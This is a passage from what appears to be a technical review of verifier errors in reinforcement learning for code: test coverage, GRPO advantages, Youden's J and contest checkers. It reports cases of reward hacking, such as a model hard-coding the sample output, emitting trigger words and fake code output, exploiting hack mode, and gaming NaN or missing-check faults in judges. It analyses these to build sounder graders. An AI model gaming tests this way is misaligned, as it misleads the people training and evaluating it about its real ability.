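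The reported TPRs do not fit this description either. If a correct program is one that passes every test, each set must accept all correct programs and have a TPR of 100%. The reported values are 71.9%, 89.1% and 91.4%, so the team must have made the labels or calculated the rates differently. The gap between 47.2% and 84.3% is probably too large to come from the labels alone, but the 3.5-point gap between the two generated sets is much less certain.

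Better models seem to make mistakes that are harder to catch. The public tests rejected 64.9% of the wrong programs from a 7B model but only 28.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. For the team's own tests, the rates were 90.7% and 84.3%. Weak models can still have low precision, as in the previous table, because they write so many wrong programs that the ones that pass outnumber the correct ones.

A high average number of tests per problem can hide thin coverage. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues counted the tests in a cleaned version of TACO and found an average of 63.5 per problem. Yet 39.7% of the problems had five tests or fewer, and 3,322, or about 27%, had only one. A single test can contain many cases, so some of these problems may be more thoroughly tested than the count suggests. The original tests caught 89.3% of a collection of wrong programs that language models had written for the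 purpose, while new tests generated with DeepSeek-R1 caught 95.6%.

The choice of tests seems to matter more than their number. Ye and colleagues cut their new test sets to about a fifth of their original size, or around 20 tests per problem. They kept tests that exposed wrong programs, along with those that had the longest and shortest inputs. The smaller sets still caught 94.7% of the wrong programs. That figure may be too high, because the team used the same method to produce the wrong programs for choosing the tests and for evaluating them.

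More demanding tests can reject correct programs that the old tests accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those accepted samples were wrong. Comparing a small test set with a larger one can therefore overstate the small set's false positives, so the contest-site verdicts that He and colleagues used are better evidence.

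### How training can exploit thin tests

These rates describe programs from models that were not trained on the tests in question. During training, a model can learn which wrong programs pass. Fu and colleagues show how this could happen with a problem about inserting numbers into a circular sequence. Its only test is the example in the statement, where the sequence is `3 6 4 5 9` and the answer is `3 1 1 0`. In simplified form, the program that defeats it is:

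```
if numbers == [3, 6, 4, 5, 9]:
    print("3 1 1 0")
else:
    print zeros
```

The example is the only test, and this program's output on it is correct. Even the strictest exact match therefore accepts the program, and the all-or-nothing reward does not help.

Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts try to solve the problem and fail, and the other passes by printing the answer given in the problem statement. That rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, and the update makes similar programs more likely. The model can reuse the trick on any problem whose tests all appear in its statement. But it must first produce such a program by chance, because the update can only reinforce what the model has already written.

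To prevent this, Fu and colleagues drop a problem from training if its only public test appears in the statement. This removes the problems that are easiest to exploit, but as described, the filter would keep a problem with two tests that both appear in the statement, and a program can store two answers almost as easily as one. A broader filter would require at least one test that is hidden from the model.

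A model can also learn to write bad programs without copying any answers. If the tests are small, a brute-force program earns the same reward as an efficient one and is usually easier to write. If almost every answer in the tests is "Yes", a program that always prints "Yes" will sometimes earn the full reward.

Thin test sets don't always lead to this. In the MBPP study that Gupta and Joshi cite, weak tests inflated the training reward, but the share of it that went to wrong programs did not grow over 800 training steps. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks, and repairing the 18 worst test sets removed about half of the errors. The wrong programs may have had no simple trick in common that the model could reuse across tasks.

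## What wrong verdicts do to the training update

GRPO compares each program with the others in its group, so one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every program in that group. The harm depends on which programs the grader misjudges and whether it misjudges them every time they appear.

### One group of eight programs

Suppose a problem allows several answers and the model writes eight programs for it. Six are correct, but only two of those six print the reference output on every test. The advantages differ greatly between exact match and a perfect special judge:

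| Programs | Reward, exact match | Advantage, exact match | Reward, perfect judge | Advantage, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, same output as the reference | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 correct, different valid output | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Exact match gives four correct programs with valid alternative outputs the same negative advantage as the two wrong programs, so the update makes all six less likely. It also penalizes the wrong programs only a third as strongly as the perfect judge does, and gives the two matching programs three times the advantage.

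Overall, the update still favors correct programs over wrong ones. The six correct programs get +0.19 on average and the wrong ones −0.58, a gap of 0.77. With the perfect judge, the gap is 2.31, three times as large.

A false positive makes the update reinforce a wrong program as strongly as the correct ones. If a loose rule accepted all six correct programs and one of the two wrong ones, the seven accepted programs would each get +0.38 and the other wrong one −2.65.

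### Groups in which no program passes

Now suppose none of the six correct programs prints the reference output. All eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

How often every correct program in a group fails to match the reference output depends on how likely each one is to match. If six of eight programs are correct and each has an independent one in ten chance of matching, all six miss in 53% of groups. If exactly one correct program matches and the other seven programs don't, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, five of them correct, get −0.38 each.

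Some training methods discard these groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out every group in which all rewards are equal, as Gupta and Joshi describe. This is reasonable, since such groups contribute nothing to the update and are common even with a correct grader. But the filter can't distinguish eight zeros caused by a faulty grader from eight caused by wrong solutions. It drops the coding problem from the batch in both cases, so the average reward over the remaining groups doesn't reflect the grader's error.

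Filters that run before training can remove a problem permanently. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each programming problem eight times, used the results to rate its difficulty from 0 to 8, and excluded the problems it never solved. They had also removed problems that need a special judge, to avoid false negatives. A team that kept those problems would still unintentionally lose many of them to the filter for unsolved problems. If DeepSeek-R1 solved a problem on all eight attempts, but only one correct program in ten matched the reference output, the filter would drop the problem 43% of the time. If only one in a hundred matched, the filter would drop the problem 92% of the time.

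Problems that survive the filter can get the wrong difficulty rating. If DeepSeek-R1 always solves a problem but only half of its programs match the expected output, the problem would get a rating of about 4. Chen and colleagues used these ratings to decide which problems each model saw in the first stage of training, so matching errors could cause an easy problem to be treated as a hard one.

Dropping a problem is probably better than training on useless verdicts, but it disproportionately removes problems that ask for any valid construction, such as a path or an ordering. A count of "too hard" problems also includes problems with broken graders. Inspection can separate these from the hard ones. In the mathematics part of *AceReason-Nemotron*, people who inspected questions that DeepSeek-R1 consistently failed often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors. A similar check of programming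 problems could find missing special judges.

### How Youden's J scales the signal

In the group of eight, exact match accepted a third of the correct programs, and the gap between correct and wrong programs shrank to a third. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the general rule. Let p be the share of the model's programs for a problem that are wrong, and let FPR be the false positive rate, which is 1 − TNR. Assume that the grader errs at random, so that every correct program has the same chance of acceptance (TPR), and so does every wrong program (FPR). In a large group:

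```
Mean reward:                      q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p
Standard deviation of rewards:    σ = √(q × (1 − q))

Average advantage if correct:     (TPR − q) / σ
Average advantage if wrong:       (FPR − q) / σ
Gap between the two:              (TPR − FPR) / σ  =  J / σ
```

The last step holds because Youden's J is TPR + TNR − 1, which equals TPR − FPR. In the worked example, exact match has a TPR of 1/3 and an FPR of 0, so J is 1/3. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43 under both graders, because two acceptances out of eight give the same spread as six out of eight. The gap is therefore 0.33/0.43 = 0.77 for exact match and 1/0.43 = 2.31 for the perfect judge.

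To turn this gap into a prediction about training, Rad and colleagues simplify the model to a single adjustable number, z, which sets p through an S-shaped curve. With a learning rate η:

```
Change in z per step:             −η × (J / σ) × p(1 − p)
Change in p per unit of z:        p(1 − p)
Change in p per step:             −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²
```

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong programs, p, rises or falls. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0. If J is 0, as with a grader that tosses a coin, training pushes p neither up nor down. If J is below 0, wrong programs gain more than correct ones, and p rises towards 1. The squared term makes learning slow when nearly all programs are wrong or nearly all are right. If the model never solves the problem, p stays at 1 under any grader.

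As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. This scaling is approximate because errors also change σ. Gupta and Joshi note that it is exact for methods that subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Random errors in code training

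Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts each. They treated the test results as correct, then flipped some verdicts at random, independently for each program. The results below are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each, measured on 594 validation problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

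| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | J | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of training changes around J = 0, as the theory predicts. The model barely improved with J at 0 and lost almost all its ability with J just below 0. The length limit on answers may have contributed to this collapse. Models can write longer answers as they get worse, and the training software gives no reward to answers over the limit, which could lower J further.

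There is weaker support for "rate, not fate", the claim that errors slow learning without changing the final result. Every run with errors ended below the clean run, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment stopped too early to show whether those runs would have caught up. For a team with a fixed budget, a delay of this size means a worse final model.

At the same J of 0.3, rejecting 70% of correct programs did less damage than accepting 70% of wrong ones. The difference is 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems, so it should be read with some caution. Rad and colleagues connect it to their prediction for the end of training, but that prediction implies the opposite. It says that the share of wrong programs falls as 1/t² over t steps if no correct programs are rejected, and only as 1/t if some are.

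The division by σ offers a better explanation. Early in training, when about 13% of programs are correct, the false-negative-heavy grader accepts only 4% of all programs. Its rewards barely vary, so σ is 0.19 and the gap J/σ is 1.56. The false-positive-heavy grader accepts 74%, so its σ is 0.44 and its gap is only 0.68. GRPO therefore amplifies rare rewards. The effect is weaker in groups of eight, because the false-negative-heavy grader rejects every program in about 73% of groups. If those groups count as zero, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, which still favours the false-negative-heavy grader. These figures treat all problems as equally hard, so they are only a guide.

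Even when errors are random, J doesn't fully predict how training will turn out. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which another team reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the benchmark MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

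### Errors that hit a whole group

Rad and colleagues flipped each verdict separately, but a grader's errors often cluster. A faulty test, for example, can affect every program in a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four ways of clustering them. They trained on 374 problems from MBPP, with three tests per problem and 16 rollouts per group. Their reward was the share of tests passed, not all or nothing. They then reversed 10% of the test results, and scored the trained models with the true results on 90 validation problems:

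| What they reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 (4 runs) | 0.884 (3 runs) |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.883 (6 runs) | 0.895 (3 runs) |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 (2 runs) | 0.869 (1 run) |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 (2 runs) | 0.835 (1 run) |
| One test for one program | 0.852 (2 runs) | 0.864 (1 run) |

Errors that hit individual programs seem to do more harm than errors that hit the whole group, although many of these figures rest on one or two runs. One reason is that reversing every result in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. If this happens to 10% of groups, 90% of updates push the right way and 10% push exactly the opposite way, which leaves 80% of the signal. Errors on single programs can instead place a wrong program above a correct one in an otherwise sound group, so that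 the same update pushes partly the right way and partly the wrong way.

Plesner and colleagues varied the error rate only for whole-group reversals. These are the results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training, averaged over two evaluations late in each run:

| Groups reversed | Runs | Validation reward | Difference from clean, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
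| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The observed loss stays below one point at error rates up to 20%, but the interval includes losses of almost three points. The interval also covers only the variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 problems could give different results. Plesner and colleagues therefore say that their results don't establish a safe error rate.

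They also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, 20 of them unequal, but this design can't show which error is worse. For each group, they used one random draw to decide whether to fail everything that had passed, and another to decide whether to pass everything that had failed. Either change alone makes all rewards in the group equal and erases the update, so swapping the two rates has essentially no effect on what the model learns. The comparison by Rad and colleagues is therefore more informative, although the difference is small.

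Plesner and colleagues drew their errors afresh each time a problem came up, which also affects how far their results apply. With 48 problems per step, 260 steps go through the training set about 33 times. At a 20% error rate, a typical problem has its results reversed about 7 times and left correct about 26 times, so the correct updates outweigh the reversed ones. If a grader instead made the same mistake on the same problem every time, all of that problem's updates would contain it. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments don't model such persistent errors.

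### Matching errors repeat

Gupta and Joshi follow *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) in separating random from systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude from the studies they reviewed that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

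The errors of exact match are systematic. If "1 4" and "2 3" are both correct answers but the reference output is "1 4", a program that prints "2 3" fails every time, so more training doesn't average the error out.

An average J over a whole dataset can therefore mislead. Suppose a grader is perfect on 90% of the problems and rejects every program on the other 10%. The average J is 0.9, but the model learns at full speed on most problems and nothing directly from the rest, however long the training lasts. Random errors with the same average J would instead slow learning slightly on every problem. J can even be negative on a single problem, for example when the stored outputs come from a reference solution with a bug, so programs with the same bug pass and correct ones fail.

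Matching errors also favour some correct programs over others, unlike random errors. When two of six correct programs match, the model is in effect trained on the narrower task of solving the problem and choosing the same answer as the reference. If it can learn this, the share of wrong programs can still fall to zero. Programs that print other valid answers disappear too, so the measured TPR rises even though the grader hasn't changed.

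The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that, even with a perfect grader, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start. Under exact match, it would concentrate on an approach that matches the reference output, even if a correct approach with different output was more common at the start.

The experiments by Egashira and colleagues come closest to testing such errors. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the correct verdict is easy to compute, and built one type of error at a time into the grader. These are the pass@1 results on new sums:

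| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
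| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed improvement. The models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection and then improved almost as usual, though OLMo3-7B ended nine points lower in one case. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector.

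A model trained under exact match might similarly learn how reference solutions tend to choose among valid answers. Many programs try candidates in increasing order and print the first that works, so the reference output is often the smallest valid answer. A model could pick up this habit on some problems and apply it to others. But if the choice depends on a detail that can't be worked out from the problem statement, such as the order in which the reference solution visits a node's neighbours, the model could match only by luck or by memorizing that problem. Egashira and colleagues point out that training gives no useful signal in a domain where the grader rejects every answer.

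None of these experiments measured whether exact match teaches code models to copy the reference's choices. If it does, a test score that also uses exact match would hide this, because the score would rise as the model learned to copy, even if the model solved no more problems.

Evidence on naturally occurring false negatives comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker rejected correct answers, mostly because of their form. Correcting those verdicts raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, so the errors did more than slow that training run. In another study they cite, such errors were strongly correlated within groups of eight rollouts (0.53, where 0 means no correlation), although question difficulty may explain part of this. Clustering alone doesn't make the whole-group results of Plesner and colleagues applicable, because the errors in their study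 changed from one pass to the next and included false positives.

### Errors that a model can exploit

False positives did far more damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Accepting answers within 10% of the correct value stopped progress early. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close enough to pass. With almost every reward equal to 1, the models had little left to learn from.

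The two trigger words led to different results because models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly solved the sum as before, while those rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. If the trigger is common when training begins and its conditional advantage is negative, training collapses. If it is positive, performance levels off below the clean result. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to die out.

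This suggests that loose matching rules are most dangerous when they accept an output that is easy to produce and usually wrong. For example, a rule that compares outputs as sets, which AReaL's developers disabled, would accept "1 2 3 … n" for every topological sorting problem, so it would probably teach a model to ignore the graph. The rule's error rate might still look low at first if few programs tried the shortcut.

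A tighter tolerance isn't always safer either. When Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted interval in half, leaving only the part above or below the correct value, the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first. But the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already get close to the right answer before training, performance collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, a relative error of 0.0001, where it levelled off. AReaL's tolerance is ten times smaller than that, and most contest problems ask for exact integers, so near misses should be less common there. The experiments matter more for problems with decimal answers, where a program that stops an approximation too early can also pass.

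An error must also produce reward reliably for models to learn to exploit it. When the grader accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models no longer exploited the word and ended close to the result of training without the error. All-or-nothing rewards may therefore give some protection, since a shortcut gets no reward unless it works on every test of a problem.

Language-model judges can also have exploitable errors. In one experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4B model as the judge, the true validation reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, Qwen3-30B, the true validation reward peaked at 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in both how many errors they make and what kind.

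Persistent false positives need not do this much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the study of weak MBPP tests mentioned earlier, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 generated tests per task, with five runs of 400 steps each. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. On new problems, the models trained with the larger test sets scored only 0.2 points higher, and the statistical analysis put the difference below 0.75 points.

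This is partly because correct and wrong programs that both pass get the same advantage, so the update favours neither. The update favours wrong programs over correct ones only when no correct program passes. Zhang found that in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test set. That figure overstates the problem, because only about half of such false positives are actually wrong. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes.

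With exact match, by contrast, whenever such a group contains a correct program that matches and a correct program that doesn't, the one that matches gets a higher advantage, so the update favors it. The small effect Zhang found on new problems is therefore weak evidence that persistent false negatives are harmless.

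## What a special judge checks

Contest organisers, who mostly call special judges checkers, have learned many of the ways in which these programs go wrong.

### Checkers in contest practice

Many organisers write their checkers with testlib, a C++ library that dates from 2005. Its author, Mike Mirzayanov, says that all Codeforces rounds use it, as do the international olympiads in informatics and regional rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC).

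By convention, as Zlobober explains in a guide on Codeforces, a checker receives the names of three files: the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer (the reference output). It ends with one of five verdicts. The testing system usually reads the verdict from the exit code, a number that every program returns when it stops. These are the default codes in Mirzayanov's source code:

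| Verdict | Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 0 | The output is valid, and optimal if the problem asks for the best answer |
| Wrong answer | 1 | The output is wrong |
| Presentation error | 2 | The output has the wrong format |
| Fail | 3 | The checker broke, or the reference output is wrong or worse than the contestant's |
| Partially correct | Depends on the score | The output earns some of the points |

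Contest organisers investigate a "fail" verdict so that a contestant doesn't lose points for the organisers' mistake. During training, usually nobody does this. In Zheng and colleagues' ScaleBox, the judge returns 0 for a valid output and 1 for any other. Python also returns 1 when a program crashes, so if a bug crashes a Python judge, ScaleBox rejects the output even if it is correct.

Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a standard for contest problems, avoids this confusion by requiring a checker to exit with code 42 to accept and 43 to reject. Any other code, including 0, means that the checker itself malfunctioned.

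### A judge for topological orders

Take a graph with four nodes and the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4. Node 1 must come first and node 4 last, but nodes 2 and 3 can go either way round. Two of the 24 possible orders are therefore valid. This judge recognises them:

```
read n and the arrows from the test input
read the tokens from the program's output
place = [0] * (n + 1)                        # 0 means "not seen yet"
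```

if the number of tokens is not n: reject     # 1. length
for each token v, at position i = 1, 2, ...:
    if v is not an integer from 1 to n: reject     # 2. range
    if place[v] is not 0: reject                   # 3. repeats
    place[v] = i
for each arrow u→v:
    if place[u] > place[v]: reject                 # 4. direction
accept
```

The first two checks cover the format. Together with the third, they ensure that every node appears exactly once, because n different numbers from 1 to n must include every number in that range. The judge does not use the reference output.

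| Output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 | accepted | All four arrows point forward |
| 1 3 2 4 | accepted | Nodes 2 and 3 swap places, but no arrow joins them |
| 1 2 4 3 | rejected by check 4 | The arrow 3→4 points from place 4 back to place 3 |
| 2 2 3 4 | rejected by check 3 | Node 2 appears twice |

If the judge's author forgets one of the checks, wrong outputs get through. These examples assume that the judge runs in Python:

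| Missing check | Wrongly accepted | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Length | an empty output | Every place is still 0, so no arrow points backwards |
| 2. Range | 1 2 3 -1 | Python takes `place[-1]` to mean the last entry, which belongs to node 4 |
| 3. Repeats | 2 2 3 4 | The missing node 1 keeps place 0 and so counts as coming first |
| 4. Direction | 1 2 4 3 | Any order of the four nodes passes, including the 22 wrong ones |

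For training, a missing length check or direction check is most dangerous. A program that prints nothing would pass on every graph without the length check, and the earlier shortcut of printing "1 2 3 … n" would pass on every graph without the direction check. Accepting −1 in place of the last node is less dangerous because hardly any program would print it.

A judge can also be too strict. If its author assumed that the smallest available node must always come next, the judge would reject "1 3 2 4", just as exact match does. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system that attacks contest solutions and their checkers, prompts a language model to look for both missing checks and overly rigid comparisons with the reference output.

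Some faults arise while the judge is reading the output. Zlobober gives the example of an output that starts with the length of a list. If a program prints −5 as the length, the judge's loop reads no numbers, and the judge treats the list as empty. Testlib's reading functions therefore let the judge specify a permitted range for each number. OI Wiki's *Special Judge*, a page in a Chinese handbook for contestants, adds that a judge should check for leftover text after the answer.

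The example task in Zheng and colleagues' documentation is to print two integers that add up to a given number c. The judge reads two integers from the first line, compares their sum with c, and ignores any further lines. Ignoring extra lines is a mild fault, because the first line must still be right. The same judge would do more harm on the earlier version of the problem, which asked for two positive integers, because it would accept "7 -2" when c is 5.

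### Problems that ask for the best answer

In an optimization problem, an output can satisfy every condition and still be wrong because a better one exists. Zlobober's example asks for the heaviest path between two nodes that visits no node twice. The sample graph has five edges:

```
Edge:      1–2   2–4   1–4   1–3   3–4
Weight:     4     2     4     5     3

Reference output for a path from 1 to 4:   1 3 4   (weight 8)
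```

The judge has one function that reads a path and checks that it starts and ends at the right nodes, repeats no node and follows existing edges. The function then returns the path's weight. The judge runs it on both outputs and compares the results:

```
program's weight < reference's weight:    wrong answer
program's weight = reference's weight:    OK
program's weight > reference's weight:    fail
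```

The path "1 2 4" is valid but weighs only 6, so it is a wrong answer. If the reference solution has a bug and the stored output is "1 2 4", a correct program that prints "1 3 4" gets the verdict "fail", which alerts the organisers. A judge that only tested whether the two weights were equal would reject the correct program and accept any program with the same bug.

A grader that can only accept or reject must still decide what to do with a valid path that beats the reference. Accepting it seems the better choice, since it proves the reference wrong. The new path may not be the best one either, so a careful team would also log these cases and repair the reference outputs.

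### When the judge must trust the reference output

A judge is usually easier to write than a solution. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) survey algorithms that return each answer with a witness, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. They observe that witness checkers are usually much simpler than the algorithms they check, and usually faster on large inputs.

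A special judge can check a topological order directly against the graph's arrows, so the order needs no separate witness. Checking an order is simpler than finding one but not much faster, since both take about one step per node and arrow.

Shortest distances are a less obvious case. Suppose a program prints D(v), the length of the shortest route from a start node to each node v, and every arrow has a positive cost. McConnell and colleagues prove that the distances are all correct if they meet three conditions:

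```
D(start) = 0
For every arrow u→v:                    D(v) ≤ D(u) + cost(u→v)
For every other node v, some arrow has: D(v) = D(u) + cost(u→v)
```

The judge uses the inequality to catch distances that are too long and the last condition to catch those that are too short. Suppose the arrows are s→a with length 2, a→b with length 3 and s→b with length 6, so the correct distance to b is 5. If a program prints 6, it breaks the inequality, because 6 is more than 2 + 3. If it prints 4, it breaks the last condition, because the two arrows into b give distances of 5 and 6. The judge can make these checks without a route-finding algorithm or a reference output.

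The proof depends on the edge weights being positive. If zero-weight edges run both ways between two nodes, each node's distance can be used to justify the other's, and the judge would accept distances that are too short. Someone writing a judge can easily miss such an assumption.

For other problems, the output alone doesn't show that it is optimal. A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a node, and a common task is to find the largest one. A judge can easily check that the printed edges form a matching and count them. To prove that no larger matching exists, it needs a witness. McConnell and colleagues describe one that labels each node with a whole number, so that every edge either touches a node labelled 1 or joins two nodes with the same label of 2 or more. If nᵢ is the number of nodes with label i, then

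```
size of any matching ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …
```

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a triangle, the label 2 on all three nodes gives a limit of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, so a matching with one edge is the largest possible. Some labelling always proves the largest matching optimal, but contest statements rarely ask for it. The judge therefore compares the number of edges with the reference's, and its verdict is only as reliable as the reference solution.

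A special judge may also need the reference output when a program reports that no answer exists. If the task is to print a topological order or "impossible", the judge can check a printed order from the graph alone. When the program prints "impossible", the judge has to use the reference output or search the graph for a cycle.

A judge can work without a reference output by solving the problem itself. OI Wiki describes a judging system, QDUOJ, that gives judges no reference output, so problem setters have to put a solver inside the judge. Any bug in that solver affects the verdicts, and the solver runs again for every output the judge checks. In their prompt for writing judges, Zheng and colleagues instead suggest using the reference output to save computation.

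Kattis allows the stored file to contain any information that helps the checker. Instead of a sample answer, a problem setter could store only the best weight, or the node labels that prove a matching optimal.

### Decimal answers

For decimal answers, testlib's standard comparison applies the same either-or rule as the ready-made checkers in CodeContests+. With a limit of ε, and apart from a tiny allowance for rounding, it accepts an output x for a reference y if:

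```
|x − y| ≤ ε    or    |x − y| ≤ ε × |y|

which is the same as    |x − y| ≤ ε × max(1, |y|)
```

The absolute limit therefore decides for answers between −1 and 1, and the relative limit for larger ones. With ε at one in a million:

| Reference | Output | Difference | Allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500002 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | rejected |
| 300 | 300.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | accepted |
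| 300 | 300.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | rejected |

Unlike a general matching rule, a judge can apply a tolerance only to the numbers that need it. If an output contains a count and an average, the judge can require the exact count and allow a small error in the average.

The reference also has to be more precise than the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.000001 and a true answer of 1/3 is stored as "0.333333", the reference is already off by a third of the tolerance. An output of 0.3333342 is within the tolerance of the true answer, but the judge rejects it because it is 0.0000012 away from the stored one.

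OI Wiki warns of a fault that lets a program pass by printing "NaN" ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. Every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. A judge that rejects an output when the error is greater than ε therefore accepts NaN, while a judge that accepts an output only when the error is at most ε rejects it. Testlib accepts NaN only if the reference is also NaN. In training, the fault would let a model earn the reward on any affected problem with a one-line program.

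### Interactive problems

In an interactive problem, a judging program called an interactor replies to what the contestant's program prints, so the contestant's program doesn't receive all its input at the start. In a simple example from a Codeforces tutorial, the interactor holds a secret number from 1 to 1,000,000,000, and the program may make up to 50 guesses. After each guess, the interactor replies 0 if the guess is too small, 2 if it is too large and 1 if it is right.

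A program that always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs at most 30 guesses, because 30 guesses can distinguish 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or about 1.07 billion. The interactor has the secret number, so it needs no reference output.

The tutorial's sample code has a serious bug. A stray line in the interactor prints the secret number to the contestant's program before the first guess. A program can read the number, print it back and win with one guess, which is a false positive. A correct program that expects 0, 1 or 2 would take the secret number for the reply to its first guess and probably fail, which is a false negative.

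An interactor can also change the hidden data during the run. ICPC's *Judging Notes* warn contestants that the judge program may adapt its input to their earlier output in order to expose errors. In the guessing game, such an interactor would give whichever reply leaves more numbers possible instead of fixing a number at the start, so no program could win by a lucky guess. At least one number must always fit all of its replies.

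Interactive judging gives a model more to exploit. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark study, found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high sometimes exploited "hack mode", which many interactive problems support, instead of solving the task, and gives an example from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship.

Builders of training sets often leave out interactive problems. Wang and colleagues removed them from CodeContests+. The ScaleBox judge reads a finished output from a file, so it cannot reply to a running program. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive problems, uses both fixed and adaptive interactors.

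Kattis also supports problems in which the same program runs several times. For example, one run could compress a message and the next restore it. The checker passes the first run's output to the second as input, so the program can't just keep the message in memory.

### Matching first, then the judge

A grader can combine a special judge with output matching. ScaleBox first compares each output with the reference, allowing for differences in whitespace and small differences in decimals. It runs the special judge only if this comparison fails, because the judge is slower.

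In the documentation's example, the program under test reads c and prints c − 1 and 1. When c is 3, the reference is "1 2" and the program prints "2 1". Matching fails, so ScaleBox runs the judge, which adds 2 and 1 and accepts the output. If the program had printed "1 2", ScaleBox would not have run the judge.

ScaleBox therefore accepts an output if either stage accepts it:

| Matching | Special judge | Final verdict |
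|---|---|---|
| accepts | doesn't run | accepted |
| rejects | accepts | accepted |
| rejects | rejects | rejected |

A correct output now fails only if both matching and the judge reject it. Suppose that on one test of a multi-answer problem, matching accepts 30 of 100 correct outputs, and the judge would accept 90% of the other 70, or 63. Together they accept 93. Matching also prevents some wrong rejections, because a faulty judge can't reject an output that has already matched.

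The same rule can also increase false positives, because the judge can't reject a wrong output that matching has accepted, but it can accept one that matching has rejected. If matching accepts 1 of 100 wrong outputs and the judge accepts 10% of the other 99, about 11 are accepted in total.

How much the matching stage contributes depends on how loose it is. An output with exactly the same text as a correct reference can't be wrong, so strict matching is safe. A numeric tolerance is riskier. Suppose the matching stage allowed a relative error of one in 100,000 on every number, and the task was to print a topological order of 200,000 nodes:

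```
Reference output:    … 199999 200000
Program's output:    … 199999 199999
```

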